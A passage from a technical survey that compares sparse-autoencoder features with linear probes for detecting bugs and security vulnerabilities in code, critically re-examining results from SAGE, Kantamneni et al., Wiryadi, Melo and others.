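| Same, but averaged over all tokens | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Same, but with the maximum over all tokens | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Best competing method | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The version in the second row is the closest to a general dictionary, although it too learned only from these datasets. On BigVul, it does much better than fine-tuning, and adding the labels helps further. A plain linear probe on the activations got 0.39 on BigVul. SAGE also trained in 2.6 hours, compared with 13.6 for the quickest fine-tuning method, because it leaves the language model unchanged.

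The good results are mostly confined to BigVul, the least trustworthy of the three datasets. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) reports that PrimeVul's creators found only 24–60% of the labels in earlier datasets to be accurate, compared with 86–92% in their own. A detector that agrees closely with labels this noisy has probably learned something about how the labels were produced as well as about vulnerabilities. Another model, StarCoder2, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. Shan and colleagues attribute SAGE's own drop to attacks missing from the language model's training data, but cleaner labels are at least as plausible a reason.

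On PrimeVul, SAGE's published precision and recall imply that it caught 178 of 549 vulnerable functions and raised 818 false alarms. They also imply an MCC of 0.22, slightly below the 0.24 in the table. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025 that the researchers only prompted, caught 85% of the vulnerable functions but raised about 9,650 alarms. SAGE has the higher MCC, while Claude has the higher balanced accuracy, at 74% against 65%. A security team that can check only a few alarms might prefer SAGE, but one that needs to catch most flaws would not.

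On PreciseBugs, SAGE performs only slightly better than chance. Its best version, on Llama 3.1 8B, has a balanced accuracy of 57%. The reported 318% gain on unseen data is a rise in Matthews correlation coefficient from 0.028 to 0.118. The reported 12.7-fold improvement in signal-to-noise ratio also comes from this dataset, on CodeLlama, where the detector's balanced accuracy is 55%.

Even these scores may overstate its performance. Many of the files are too long for some of the models, so the researchers cut them to 4,096 tokens around the known location of the bug or the fix. All the methods had this advantage, but someone scanning new code wouldn't know where to cut.

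Some of the PreciseBugs figures are also inconsistent. For three of the four language models, SAGE's MCC is higher than its published precision, recall and balanced accuracy imply; for CodeLlama, they imply an MCC of about 0.08. The same three measures imply that about 21% of SAGE's test files were vulnerable, compared with 19% to 20% for most competitors and 17% for the versions that combine all tokens. The detectors therefore don't seem to have been tested on exactly the same files, and differences of a few hundredths between rows mean little.

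Shan and colleagues conclude that SAGE learns universal features of defects that don't depend on syntax, and contrast it with Gemini 3 Pro, whose MCC on Kotlin was −0.50. But the Kotlin test set has only six files, one of them vulnerable. The researchers advise caution about the languages with the least data, and the same caution should apply to their claim about universal features.

The paper lists no validation set, so the researchers may have chosen SAGE's layer by its test score, which is also a concern with the Java study. This would matter much less for SAGE, because BigVul and PrimeVul together have tens of thousands of test functions, compared with 36 in the Java study.

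### Tracing the decision instead of training a detector

Two other projects from 2026 examine the internals of models that already classify code when asked. *ContractLens* searches for layers and neurons that help a language model recognise malicious smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). It aims to control for surface cues. Al Atiiq and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B classify 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable, and traced its decisions with transcoders.

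One study found that the attention heads that differed most between vulnerable and safe code focused more sharply on the safe code. It calls these heads safety detectors and proposes that the model labels code as vulnerable when they detect no familiar protection, such as a bounds check. If so, an attacker could get the model to label vulnerable code as safe by adding irrelevant checks.

Their ablations fit poorly with the idea that these heads signal safety. Switching off such a head should make the model call more safe functions vulnerable. When they switched off one of the five top-ranked heads, the model still labelled 95% of the safe functions as safe, but it recognised only 61% of the vulnerable ones. Zeroing 20 neurons in layer 7 had a similar effect, cutting recognition of vulnerable functions to 51%. They report no comparison with zeroing 20 random neurons.

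Both percentages start from 100% because the researchers ran the ablations only on functions the model had classified correctly. The published figures are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the intact model classified correctly, it identified only 83 of the 236 vulnerable functions and answered "safe" most of the time. A default of "safe" would be the opposite of the one the safety-detector account requires.

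## Do features detect vulnerabilities better than a plain linear probe?

So far, studies have mostly compared features with weak baselines, such as fine-tuned models with little training data. A linear probe is a stronger baseline. It uses the same activations and needs only labeled examples, whereas a dictionary requires a separate, much larger training run. If a probe detects vulnerable code just as well, the dictionary is worth training only if it has some other advantage, perhaps that it covers kinds of flaws the labels don't or shows a reviewer what is wrong.

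### A feature with a threshold is a linear probe

Suppose feature i raises an alarm whenever its activation exceeds a threshold t. ReLU only changes negative values, so if t is zero or more,

fᵢ(x) > t exactly when eᵢ · x + (bᵢ − t) > 0

The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights eᵢ and bias bᵢ − t. In the invented dictionary from the first section, a detector that triggers when the undefined-name feature exceeds 2 is the same as a probe with weights (0, 1.25, 0) and bias −2. A single feature therefore can't beat the best possible linear probe on the same activation vector.

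Researchers fit a probe to a limited number of examples, so it may be far from the best possible probe. A probe on CodeLlama 7B has 4,096 weights to fit, so it can easily pick up chance patterns in a small training set. Choosing one feature from a fixed list reduces this risk, so a feature could detect vulnerabilities better than a probe when labels are scarce or wrong.

A classifier that combines many features applies ReLU to each one before adding them up, so it can also learn a nonlinear boundary between "vulnerable" and "safe", which a linear probe can't. But it loses any information that none of its features capture.

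### Features against probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether these possible advantages appear in practice, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, none of which involved vulnerable code. The tasks included judging whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another.

For each task, they ran the prompts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation vector at the last token. They converted this vector into features using public dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those features. They compared it with logistic regression (with and without compressing the activations first), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees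 and a small neural network, all given the full activations.

The researchers' "quiver of arrows" scoring rule simulates someone who tries every available method on validation data and uses the best one. They applied the rule with and without the feature-based classifiers among the options, and computed the test AUROC of the method chosen each time. Choosing on validation data avoids selecting a method by its test score, a concern with the Java study.

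With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the rule picked a feature-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers also tested whether features helped under worse conditions by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the training labels. On average, features gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The researchers replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

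Features also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. A bug feature chosen on Python code could fail on Java in the same way.

The most relevant case for bugs is a feature that appears to fire on ungrammatical sentences. Its AUROC was only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset, but many of its apparent false positives were ungrammatical. On 1,000 of the sentences, a vote of three language models differed from the dataset's label 25% of the time. Where the two differed, the single feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

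This is encouraging for vulnerability detection, where wrong labels are common. The dictionary was trained without the grammar labels, so errors in those labels could not affect the feature's direction. But over all the sentences, the feature and logistic regression agreed with the vote about equally often. If the feature did better on the disputed quarter, it must have done worse on the rest. The researchers were also able to find the mislabeled sentences using logistic regression when they looked.

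### The dispute over baselines

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that features did slightly better than probes, and *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* also found an advantage for features on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the baselines in both earlier studies were too weak.

Bricken's team used one dataset and took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. For the probe, they took the highest value of each number in the activation vector. The maximum is more informative for a vulnerability feature, where it is the strongest sign of a vulnerability anywhere in the program. It means little for a raw number because superposition makes each number part of many concepts, so the highest value may come from a token that has nothing to do with security.

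A better baseline learns which tokens matter. The attention probe that Kantamneni's team used computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with weights aₜ proportional to exp(q · xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t, q determines how much each token counts, v determines what the probe measures there, and the weights add up to one. On a subset of the datasets, taking each feature's maximum across tokens raised the share of tasks on which features did best from 2.2% to 19.6% when the probes used only the last token. When attention probes were added to the comparison, the share fell to 8.7%. The other study also compared features from many tokens with probes on a single token.

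Kantamneni et al. present their work as one data point rather than a final judgment on dictionaries, and accept that more tuning might help features. But later evidence from code also favors linear probes. When Vasson et al. detected the roles of variables, a linear probe on the full activations beat both the best single feature and a probe on 64 features. Vulnerabilities may differ from variable roles, but anyone who claims that features detect them better should have to show that features beat a good probe.

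### Probes against the model's own answer

Most probe studies on code test whether a probe finds flaws that the model misses when asked directly. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained one linear probe for each of five open models, using pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions. The pairs covered path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. No software project appeared in both the training and test sets.

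On 152 held-out functions with the same four kinds of flaw, the probes had an AUROC of 0.77–0.85 and were right 72–77% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 49–52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

The harder test used real vulnerabilities of kinds absent from the training data. In 147 cases, the fix changed a single function, so Wiryadi could check whether the probe gave the vulnerable version a higher score than the fixed one. For the model's own answer, the corresponding score was the probability of "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the function is vulnerable:

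| Model | Probe | Asked directly | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 49% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61% | 34% | 45% |
| Devstral-Small | 67% | 49% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 50% | 56% |

The probe has the highest score in every row, but it still ranks roughly a third or more of the pairs wrongly, compared with half for guessing. Its lead over a model that reasons first is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

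DeepSeek-Coder's 34% is odd because it is well below chance. Unless ties account for it, the model's answer does contain information, and reading a higher probability of "yes" as "safe" would rank about 66% of the pairs correctly and beat the probe. One possible reason for the reversal is that the fixed function contains visible security checks, which the model may associate with danger.

The models' written answers were even less useful, because they gave the same word for both versions of a function in 72–97% of cases. Other studies also find that asking the model directly is a weak baseline. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), the 14-billion-parameter QwenCoder recognised only 25% of vulnerable programs when asked, partly because 27% of its answers were unusable. In *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026), an attention probe was right about 60% of the time on PrimeVul,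 while the same models' direct answers were close to chance. Ribeiro, Nadi and colleagues studied ordinary correctness rather than security, and found that a direction in the activations ranked programs better than the model's output probabilities or stated confidence did.

So the activations contain information about security that the model's answers don't reliably reflect. Beating those answers is therefore a low standard for a feature, and a simple probe can probably meet it too. However, Wiryadi's preliminary probes for flaws found mainly in C and C++ scored no better than chance, so even this standard may be too high for some languages or kinds of flaw.

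### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Probes can also predict whether a model is about to write an incorrect program. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and it solved 40% on the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.88. Di Cicco chose the probe's layer and settings using only the training data, and repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits.

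Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.66. To control for this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what was left. The probe's AUROC was still 0.84.

Prompt length is only a rough measure of difficulty, though. The problems come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that recognised only the tier might do quite well. A baseline that uses only the tier would show how much the probe improves on it. Di Cicco also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which programs would exceed that limit. The published margin of ±0.008 is too narrow because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 problems. A fresh set of problems could easily move the result by 0.03.

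Tahimic and Cheng's best error-predicting feature, which they also read at the last prompt token, had an AUROC of about 0.6. The studies used different models and exercises, so their results don't establish that probes beat features by a wide margin. If LiveCodeBench has a wider range of difficulty, success on it is easier to predict by any method. A fair comparison would fit a probe to Gemma 2 2B on Tahimic and Cheng's exercises and would take very little work.

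Forecasting insecure code is harder. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) tested tiny changes to prompts from CWEval, a benchmark that checks each generated program for both function and security. The study tried 18 changes at every token, ranging from a single wrong letter to a similar word. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder 33B to omit the check that keeps files extracted from an archive inside the intended folder.

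They then trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and CWE to predict, from the last token of the altered prompt, whether the resulting program would be both working and secure. They used only combinations where at least 10% of the changes flipped the result. For each model, they chose between logistic regression and a small neural network, so some of these probes may not be linear. The average AUROC was about 0.70, with clear differences between flaws:

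| Kind of flaw | Typical fix | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling, such as SQL injection | Add a check or clean the input | 0.75 | 0.64–0.86 |
| Insecure defaults, such as a weak cipher | Change one setting | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines a function's overall structure, including whether it will have a check, before writing it, but chooses specific settings only as it writes them. If so, the end of the prompt would be the wrong place to look for a weak cipher with a probe or feature. They propose testing this by applying probes while the model writes. The difference between the two groups is plausible but tentative, because the researchers drew up the groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores.

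It is also unclear how much of this concerns security. Programs that don't work also count as failures, and probes that predicted only whether the program works did about equally well. The training and test sets also contain variants of the same prompts, so a probe could learn that damage to a certain sentence causes trouble in one task, which wouldn't help with a new task.

### A consistent shift between overlapping groups

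Probes did worse on C, where Melo and colleagues got an AUROC of at most 0.65 for single functions but correctly ranked 87–88% of pairs of versions by risk along one direction. They attribute the gap to what they call relational encoding, meaning that the activations show which of two versions is riskier much more clearly than whether one function is vulnerable.

Here are some invented scores along such a direction:

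| Function | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an image file | 12 | 11 |
| Checks a password | 7 | 6 |
| Writes a log entry | 3 | 2 |

Each patch lowers the score by 1, but the patched image reader still scores higher than the vulnerable password check. The vulnerable function scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings of a vulnerable function with a patched one, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. No threshold classifies more than four of the six functions correctly.

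The scores depend mostly on what a function does and only slightly on whether it is safe. With n pairs spaced out like these, the AUROC is (n + 1) / (2n), which falls toward 0.5 as pairs are added. For 100 pairs it would be 0.505, even though the direction ranks the two functions in every pair correctly. Real scores are less extreme. If they follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.65 means that the shift between safe and vulnerable functions is a little over half the standard deviation within each group.

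The pattern held in eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and in three collections of C code with 423 to 4,101 pairs each. A direction computed from one family of flaws correctly ranked an average of 84% of pairs from other families, though only 70–75% when injection flaws were involved. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, whose AUROC peaked at 0.64, didn't help.

Both numbers warrant caution. For the classifier, the researchers compressed the activations to 50 dimensions, which kept 61% of the variance, but they ranked the pairs using the full activations. The compression could easily have removed a small, consistent shift. Using 100 dimensions changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a probe on the full activations might score above 0.65.

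The 87–88% may be too high. Vulnerable functions in the main dataset were 20% longer on average, and the main text reports length-controlled results only for the classifier, not for the ranking. More importantly, the vulnerable version is always the one from before an edit, so the direction might partly represent "older code" or "code that somebody later tidied up". Melo's team acknowledge this and would like to test the direction on edits unrelated to security, but the C++ refactoring dataset they found has only 16 examples. Wiryadi's probes ranked only 61–67% of pairs correctly when both the dataset and the kinds of flaw were new, which might reflect the same problem, although the languages and methods also differ.

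### What this means for one feature and one threshold

A feature that follows a relational direction would make a poor alarm, because changing its threshold mostly changes which functions it gets wrong.

A dictionary can also lose the ranking. Suppose a feature points along the direction in the table but has a bias of −8. Its activations are 4 and 3 for the two image readers, and ReLU sets all the others to zero. The password check and the log writer then get the same score before and after the patch, whereas a probe's raw score would still rank the two versions of each.

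The feature could do better if it fired on only a few tokens. Melo's classifiers used the average over a whole function, or the last token, and a missing check may affect only a few tokens. A feature that fires almost only where the check should be would stand out there, whereas averaging would dilute the signal. The limit from the start of this section doesn't apply, because ReLU acts at each token before any averaging. But an attention probe can also pick out a few tokens, so the feature would have an advantage over a crude probe but not necessarily over a good one.

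Relational information is most useful when there is other code to compare with, as in code review, where every proposed change comes with the code it replaces. A tool could flag changes that move the score in the risky direction. A feature could serve the same purpose if its activation rises when an edit removes a check. Newly generated code has no earlier version, so the tool would need to compare the function with similar functions or with a second attempt at the same task.

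### The comparison that is missing

SAGE comes closest to comparing features and probes on the same vulnerable code. On BigVul, a classifier using features from a dictionary trained without bug labels clearly beat a plain linear probe. This is evidence for using many features together, but BigVul's labels are unreliable, and the dictionary was trained only on functions from that dataset. The gain might also come from having 65,536 nonlinear features, whether or not they represent anything meaningful.

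The Java study had no probe at all, and none of the probe studies on code security tested dictionary features. That leaves open whether the features in a general-purpose dictionary, the kind that might contain a readable "unsafe code" feature, detect vulnerabilities better than a good probe. An experiment to settle it could go as follows:

1. Use a model with a public dictionary and pairs of functions with well-checked labels, such as PrimeVul. Keep each pair and each project on one side of the split.
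2. Give both sides the same layer and the same tokens. Test the best single feature, a classifier on 16 or 128 features, and one on the whole dictionary against a linear probe and an attention probe.
3. Train a separate probe for each kind of flaw too, as *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) does, since a dictionary can use different features for different flaws.
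4. Add a fake dictionary with the same number of features but random directions. If it does as well as the real one, the learned features are not the reason for any gain.
5. Choose all settings on validation data, then report the AUROC for single functions, the share of pairs ranked correctly, and the number of false alarms when vulnerable functions are rare.
6. Repeat everything with 20, 200 and 2,000 labeled functions, and with kinds of flaw that are missing from the training data.

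Kantamneni et al.'s results suggest that probes would outperform features in most of these comparisons. Features have the best chance with 20 labels, because a probe must then fit thousands of weights to very little data.

A dictionary that detects vulnerabilities less accurately than a probe could still be useful if its features helped people understand the alarms. To test this, an experiment could give reviewers the same flagged functions with either the names of the active features or the tokens that raised the probe's score most. If the names helped reviewers find flaws or dismiss false alarms faster, a somewhat less accurate detector might be the better choice. For a fair comparison, researchers should try to interpret the probe too. Kantamneni's team point out that they can run it over a large body of text and read the passages where it scores highest, just as they do to name a feature.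 However, they can't easily split the probe's single score into separate reasons.

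## Do the features track the error itself or words that go with errors?

A feature that fires on buggy code might be responding to the error itself or to surface cues that tend to accompany errors, such as misspelled names, "FIXME" comments and long, tangled functions. Buggy programs usually contain both, so ordinary examples can't show which one the feature responds to. Only programs that contain the error without the cues, or the cues without the error, can distinguish the two.

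### One typo, four programs

In the function that Templeton and colleagues used, the header names two inputs, left and right, and the next line misspells one of them. Changing the spelling in either place gives four versions. The last two columns show whether the feature should fire on the return line:

| Program | Does a call work? | Error hypothesis | Cue hypothesis (typo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| def add(left, right): return left + right | Yes | No | No |
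| def add(left, right): return left + rihgt | No | Yes | Yes |
| def add(left, rihgt): return left + rihgt | Yes | No | Yes |
| def add(left, rihgt): return left + right | No | Yes | No |

The third program contains the typo twice but has no error, because a misspelled input name works in Python as long as the spelling is consistent. The fourth has no typo in its return line, but it fails because "right" is undefined. These last two programs would help distinguish a feature that tracks errors from one that tracks typos, but the tests that Templeton and colleagues describe include neither.

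Even these four programs can't distinguish a feature that tracks the error from one that fires on any name that hasn't appeared earlier in the function. The line "return abs(left)" would distinguish them, since "abs" is new to the function but Python already defines it.

A feature could detect the division by zero in 1 / 0 from the characters alone. That is harder when a program sets n to the length of an empty list and later divides by n. A feature that fires on both is much better evidence that features track the error itself than one that fires only on 1 / 0.

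The same idea works as a set of edits. Suppose the starting program is the second one in the table, with the comment "FIXME: crashes" above the return line:

| Edit | Is the program still wrong? | Error hypothesis | Cue hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename left, right and rihgt to a, b and c | Yes | Keeps firing | Stops, if the cue is the typo |
| Delete the comment | Yes | Keeps firing | Stops, if the cue is the comment |
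| Define the odd name by adding "rihgt = right" before the return line | No | Stops | Keeps firing |
| In another function, which divides by the length of a list and then checks for an empty list, move the check to the top | No | Stops | Keeps firing |

The last edit fixes the bug without adding or removing any tokens, so a detector that only counts words could not detect it. Real features will probably give mixed results, such as activation that drops by a third when the comment is removed. A limited search found no study that tested a bug feature with such a set of edits, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

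### A test on reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually thorough attempt to separate reasoning from the words that go with it. Earlier researchers had looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on worked solutions and other text. But worked solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature for "wait" would pass that comparison easily.

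They first give a theoretical reason to expect this. In their model, an activation on reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, and g is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread over many other directions. If the dictionary's directions are all perpendicular, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. For example, if the cue has size 3 and g also has an overall size of 3 but is spread over 100 directions, g is only about 0.3 in each. With λ = 2, the sparse code shrinks the cue to 2 and usually sets the other 100 coordinates to zero.

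Whether this applies to bugs depends on how the model represents them. Errors take many forms, which fits the role of g. But if the model marks all errors along one stable direction, that direction costs no more to keep than a cue does, and the argument gives no reason to expect the dictionary to lose it. Ma and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for their experiments, which had three steps:

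1. **Choose candidates.** They sampled 1,000 passages from each collection of reasoning text and from general web text, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation.
2. **Inject cues.** For each candidate, they found the tokens that activate it most and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. They tried single tokens, short sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
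3. **Search for counterexamples.** For features that hardly responded to the injected tokens, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detects and then tried to prove that it doesn't detect reasoning. It wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature would stay quiet. A passage of the first kind counted if it reached half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds and ended early once it had three of each.

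Ma and colleagues did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly with Google's Gemma 3 models. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to injected tokens, depending on the combination. Those figures include small effects, and each feature was classified by its strongest response to any kind of injection, which made it more likely to qualify by chance. In the 14 combinations in the main results, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect.

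The third step covered 248 features from those 14 combinations, and none passed. Gemini classified 236 with high confidence as false leads. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

The test that produced the result of zero out of 248 is very strict. An adversary with ten rounds can probably find three failures in almost any detector, including a useful one. The result would be more informative if a feature already known to track its concept had survived the same search. The injection results are easier to interpret because they measure how much a fixed change affects each feature.

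Ma and colleagues also steered one model with its top three features. All three lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so this drop probably reflects general damage to the model's answers. Ma and colleagues don't regard steering as a reliable sign of what a feature represents.

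They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. A feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or the information could be spread over many features. Both are also possible for bugs.

### How to run the test on code

Researchers choose most bug features the way Ma's team chose candidates, by comparing activations on two groups of programs. Injecting cues needs more care in code, because inserting "rihgt" at a random place in a working program would usually break it, and a feature that tracks errors should then fire. The cue has to go in a comment, a string or a properly defined name, and the researcher has to rerun the program's tests to confirm that it still works.

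Rewrites of code are also much easier to check than paraphrases of reasoning. Ma's team had to trust a language model to preserve the reasoning, whereas researchers studying a bug can rename the variables, change the layout and reorder independent lines, then run the failing test to check that the bug is still there.

Counting failures would also be better than searching for three of them. Suppose a feature fires on 150 of 200 buggy programs that lack the usual cues and on 10 of 200 correct programs that contain them. It would mostly track errors, even though Gemini could easily find three buggy programs it misses and three correct ones it fires on.

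Existing results cover only small parts of this test. The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet passed one part by not activating on a misspelled word, the injected cue, in English directions. Tahimic and Cheng's error predictor can't pass, because they read it before the model has written any code.

A feature's layer is a weaker clue to whether it tracks errors or words. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's activation came from its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, the share was lower in the middle layers than near the beginning or end. The Java study searched every layer of its two models. If a high-scoring feature came from one of the first layers, that would be a reason to suspect it detects words.

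### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature that follows words doesn't require a model that understands code, so similar features should appear in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests this by comparing dictionaries trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to dictionaries trained on copies that have random weights. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens had been highlighted. In the largest models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

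Another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, suggests why. The network could not recognise repeated words, and the scores fell to near chance. A network therefore seems to need little more than the ability to tell words apart for its features to look interpretable.

Features in deeper layers of the trained models still fired on a wider variety of tokens, as measured by entropy, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. This suggests a quick check of which tokens a bug feature fires on. If nearly all its activation falls on "None" or "except", it is probably a word detector. But firing on varied tokens is only weak evidence that a feature tracks the error itself, because the control with changing vectors also had high entropy.

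Researchers could also run a whole bug benchmark through a copy of the model with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned that an undefined name is a mistake. If its best features detected bugs nearly as well as the trained model's, the benchmark could be solved from surface cues.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They first tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. Words such as "None" appear in code constantly, while any particular mistake is rare,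 so a dictionary is more likely to have a feature for the word than for the mistake.

They then trained ordinary dictionaries on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions that kept some parts random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features.

The editing result is less damaging than it looks because it comes from a version whose directions could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can satisfy that rule and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a particular concept. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training could still align directions with concepts far more closely than chance would. When the researchers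 fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62.

In the test by Korznikov and colleagues most relevant to bug detectors, the encoder weights were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and the direction it writes. The best single feature for each of several classification tasks was right about 65% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary dictionary and 50% for guessing. Some tasks involved recognising programming languages, but none involved recognising bugs. With more than 70,000 random features to choose from, some will match almost any distinction by luck. A bug feature picked from a large dictionary should therefore outperform the best random feature, and Tahimic and Cheng's result, an AUROC of about 0.6, may not meet that standard. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate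 dictionaries, not as a rejection of SAEs.

### Features that are narrower than their names

If a feature tracks words that go with errors, it should also miss errors when those words are absent. The sensitivity scores of Tian and colleagues can't test this, because they are based on passages that imitate the feature's own examples, and these will probably repeat a cue such as "FIXME". A better test would use programs written to contain the same kind of error without the words in the examples.

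In one of their preliminary experiments, adding an automatic description of the feature to the imitation prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it. After reading samples, they suspected that the descriptions were sometimes too general. A label such as "errors in code" could easily have the same problem if the feature covers only a few familiar kinds of error.

Their scores also cover few rare features. They kept only features with at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens of general text. This requirement and their test on shortened passages left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the million-feature dictionary. They would probably have dropped a feature for an unusual coding mistake.

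### Shortcuts in vulnerability detection

Research on vulnerability detectors shows how far cues alone can go. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, described each function in PrimeVul with 23 simple numbers, such as how many loops, local variables and "goto" statements it has. They trained ordinary classifiers on these numbers and compared them with other detectors:

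| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, a small code model fine-tuned for the task | 20.7% |
| The 23 code metrics | 20.3% |
| StarCoder 2, fine-tuned (7 billion parameters) | 17.1% |
| Static analysers, best result | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% |

Using only the number of local variables gave over 90% of the full set's F1. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its low score is weak evidence about what current models can do when asked. The comparison with the fine-tuned detectors is more relevant, because they are trained on labels and most methods for choosing bug features also use labels.

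SAGE, Shan and colleagues' detector, uses tens of thousands of features, and its published counts imply an F1 of about 23% on PrimeVul. That is not far above what the baseline classifier gets from counting variables and loops, though the test sets may not be identical.

Two detectors can get the same scores using different information, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for a causal link between the metrics and the models' predictions. They replaced each function with its version from the previous or next change to the project, then measured how well the changes in the metrics explained the changes in a model's prediction. The metrics explained 42% of the variance for UniXcoder, 38% and 25% for two other small models, and almost nothing for the two large ones.

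This is weaker than a true intervention because a real code change alters many things at once. For example, adding a missing bounds check adds an "if" statement and may also remove the vulnerability. Since the large models don't detect vulnerabilities any better, the researchers suspect that these models rely on other simple properties. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) removed even more information by training simple classifiers on word counts, which ignore word order. These classifiers got results comparable to those of leading detectors.

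They also found that for more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets, nobody could decide from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. In one example, a function from a machine-learning library divides by an input called num_splits. It crashes if that input is zero, but other code may already guarantee that it never is, so the same text could be vulnerable in one program and safe in another.

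If the flaw depends on code that the model hasn't seen, no feature can respond to the flaw itself, however well the model understands programs. At best, a feature could indicate that the division is risky. When a detector scores highly on such functions, at least part of the score must come from something other than the flaw.

Tests on vulnerable and patched versions of a function remove many of these shortcuts, since the two versions are usually similar in length and vocabulary. Risse and colleagues summarise earlier work in which Risse and Böhme found that leading detectors did barely better than chance at telling the two versions apart. Risse and Böhme also used edits that preserve a program's meaning to show that detectors relied on details unrelated to the label. Training on such edits made the detectors robust only to the particular edits used. A fair test of a bug feature should therefore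 include some kinds of edit that were not used to choose the feature.

### What cue features are good for

A feature that responds to cues can still be useful. The code metrics don't measure security, but their F1 is more than four times that of guessing. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with long functions that have many variables, and a feature that responds to such functions would help find them.

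Cues such as misspelled names and "FIXME" comments can disappear while the errors remain. Code from a language model probably contains fewer of these cues than code from people, so a feature that relies on them could work on old projects but miss the mistakes in newly generated programs. An attacker could also remove the cues by renaming variables and deleting comments, without changing what the program does.

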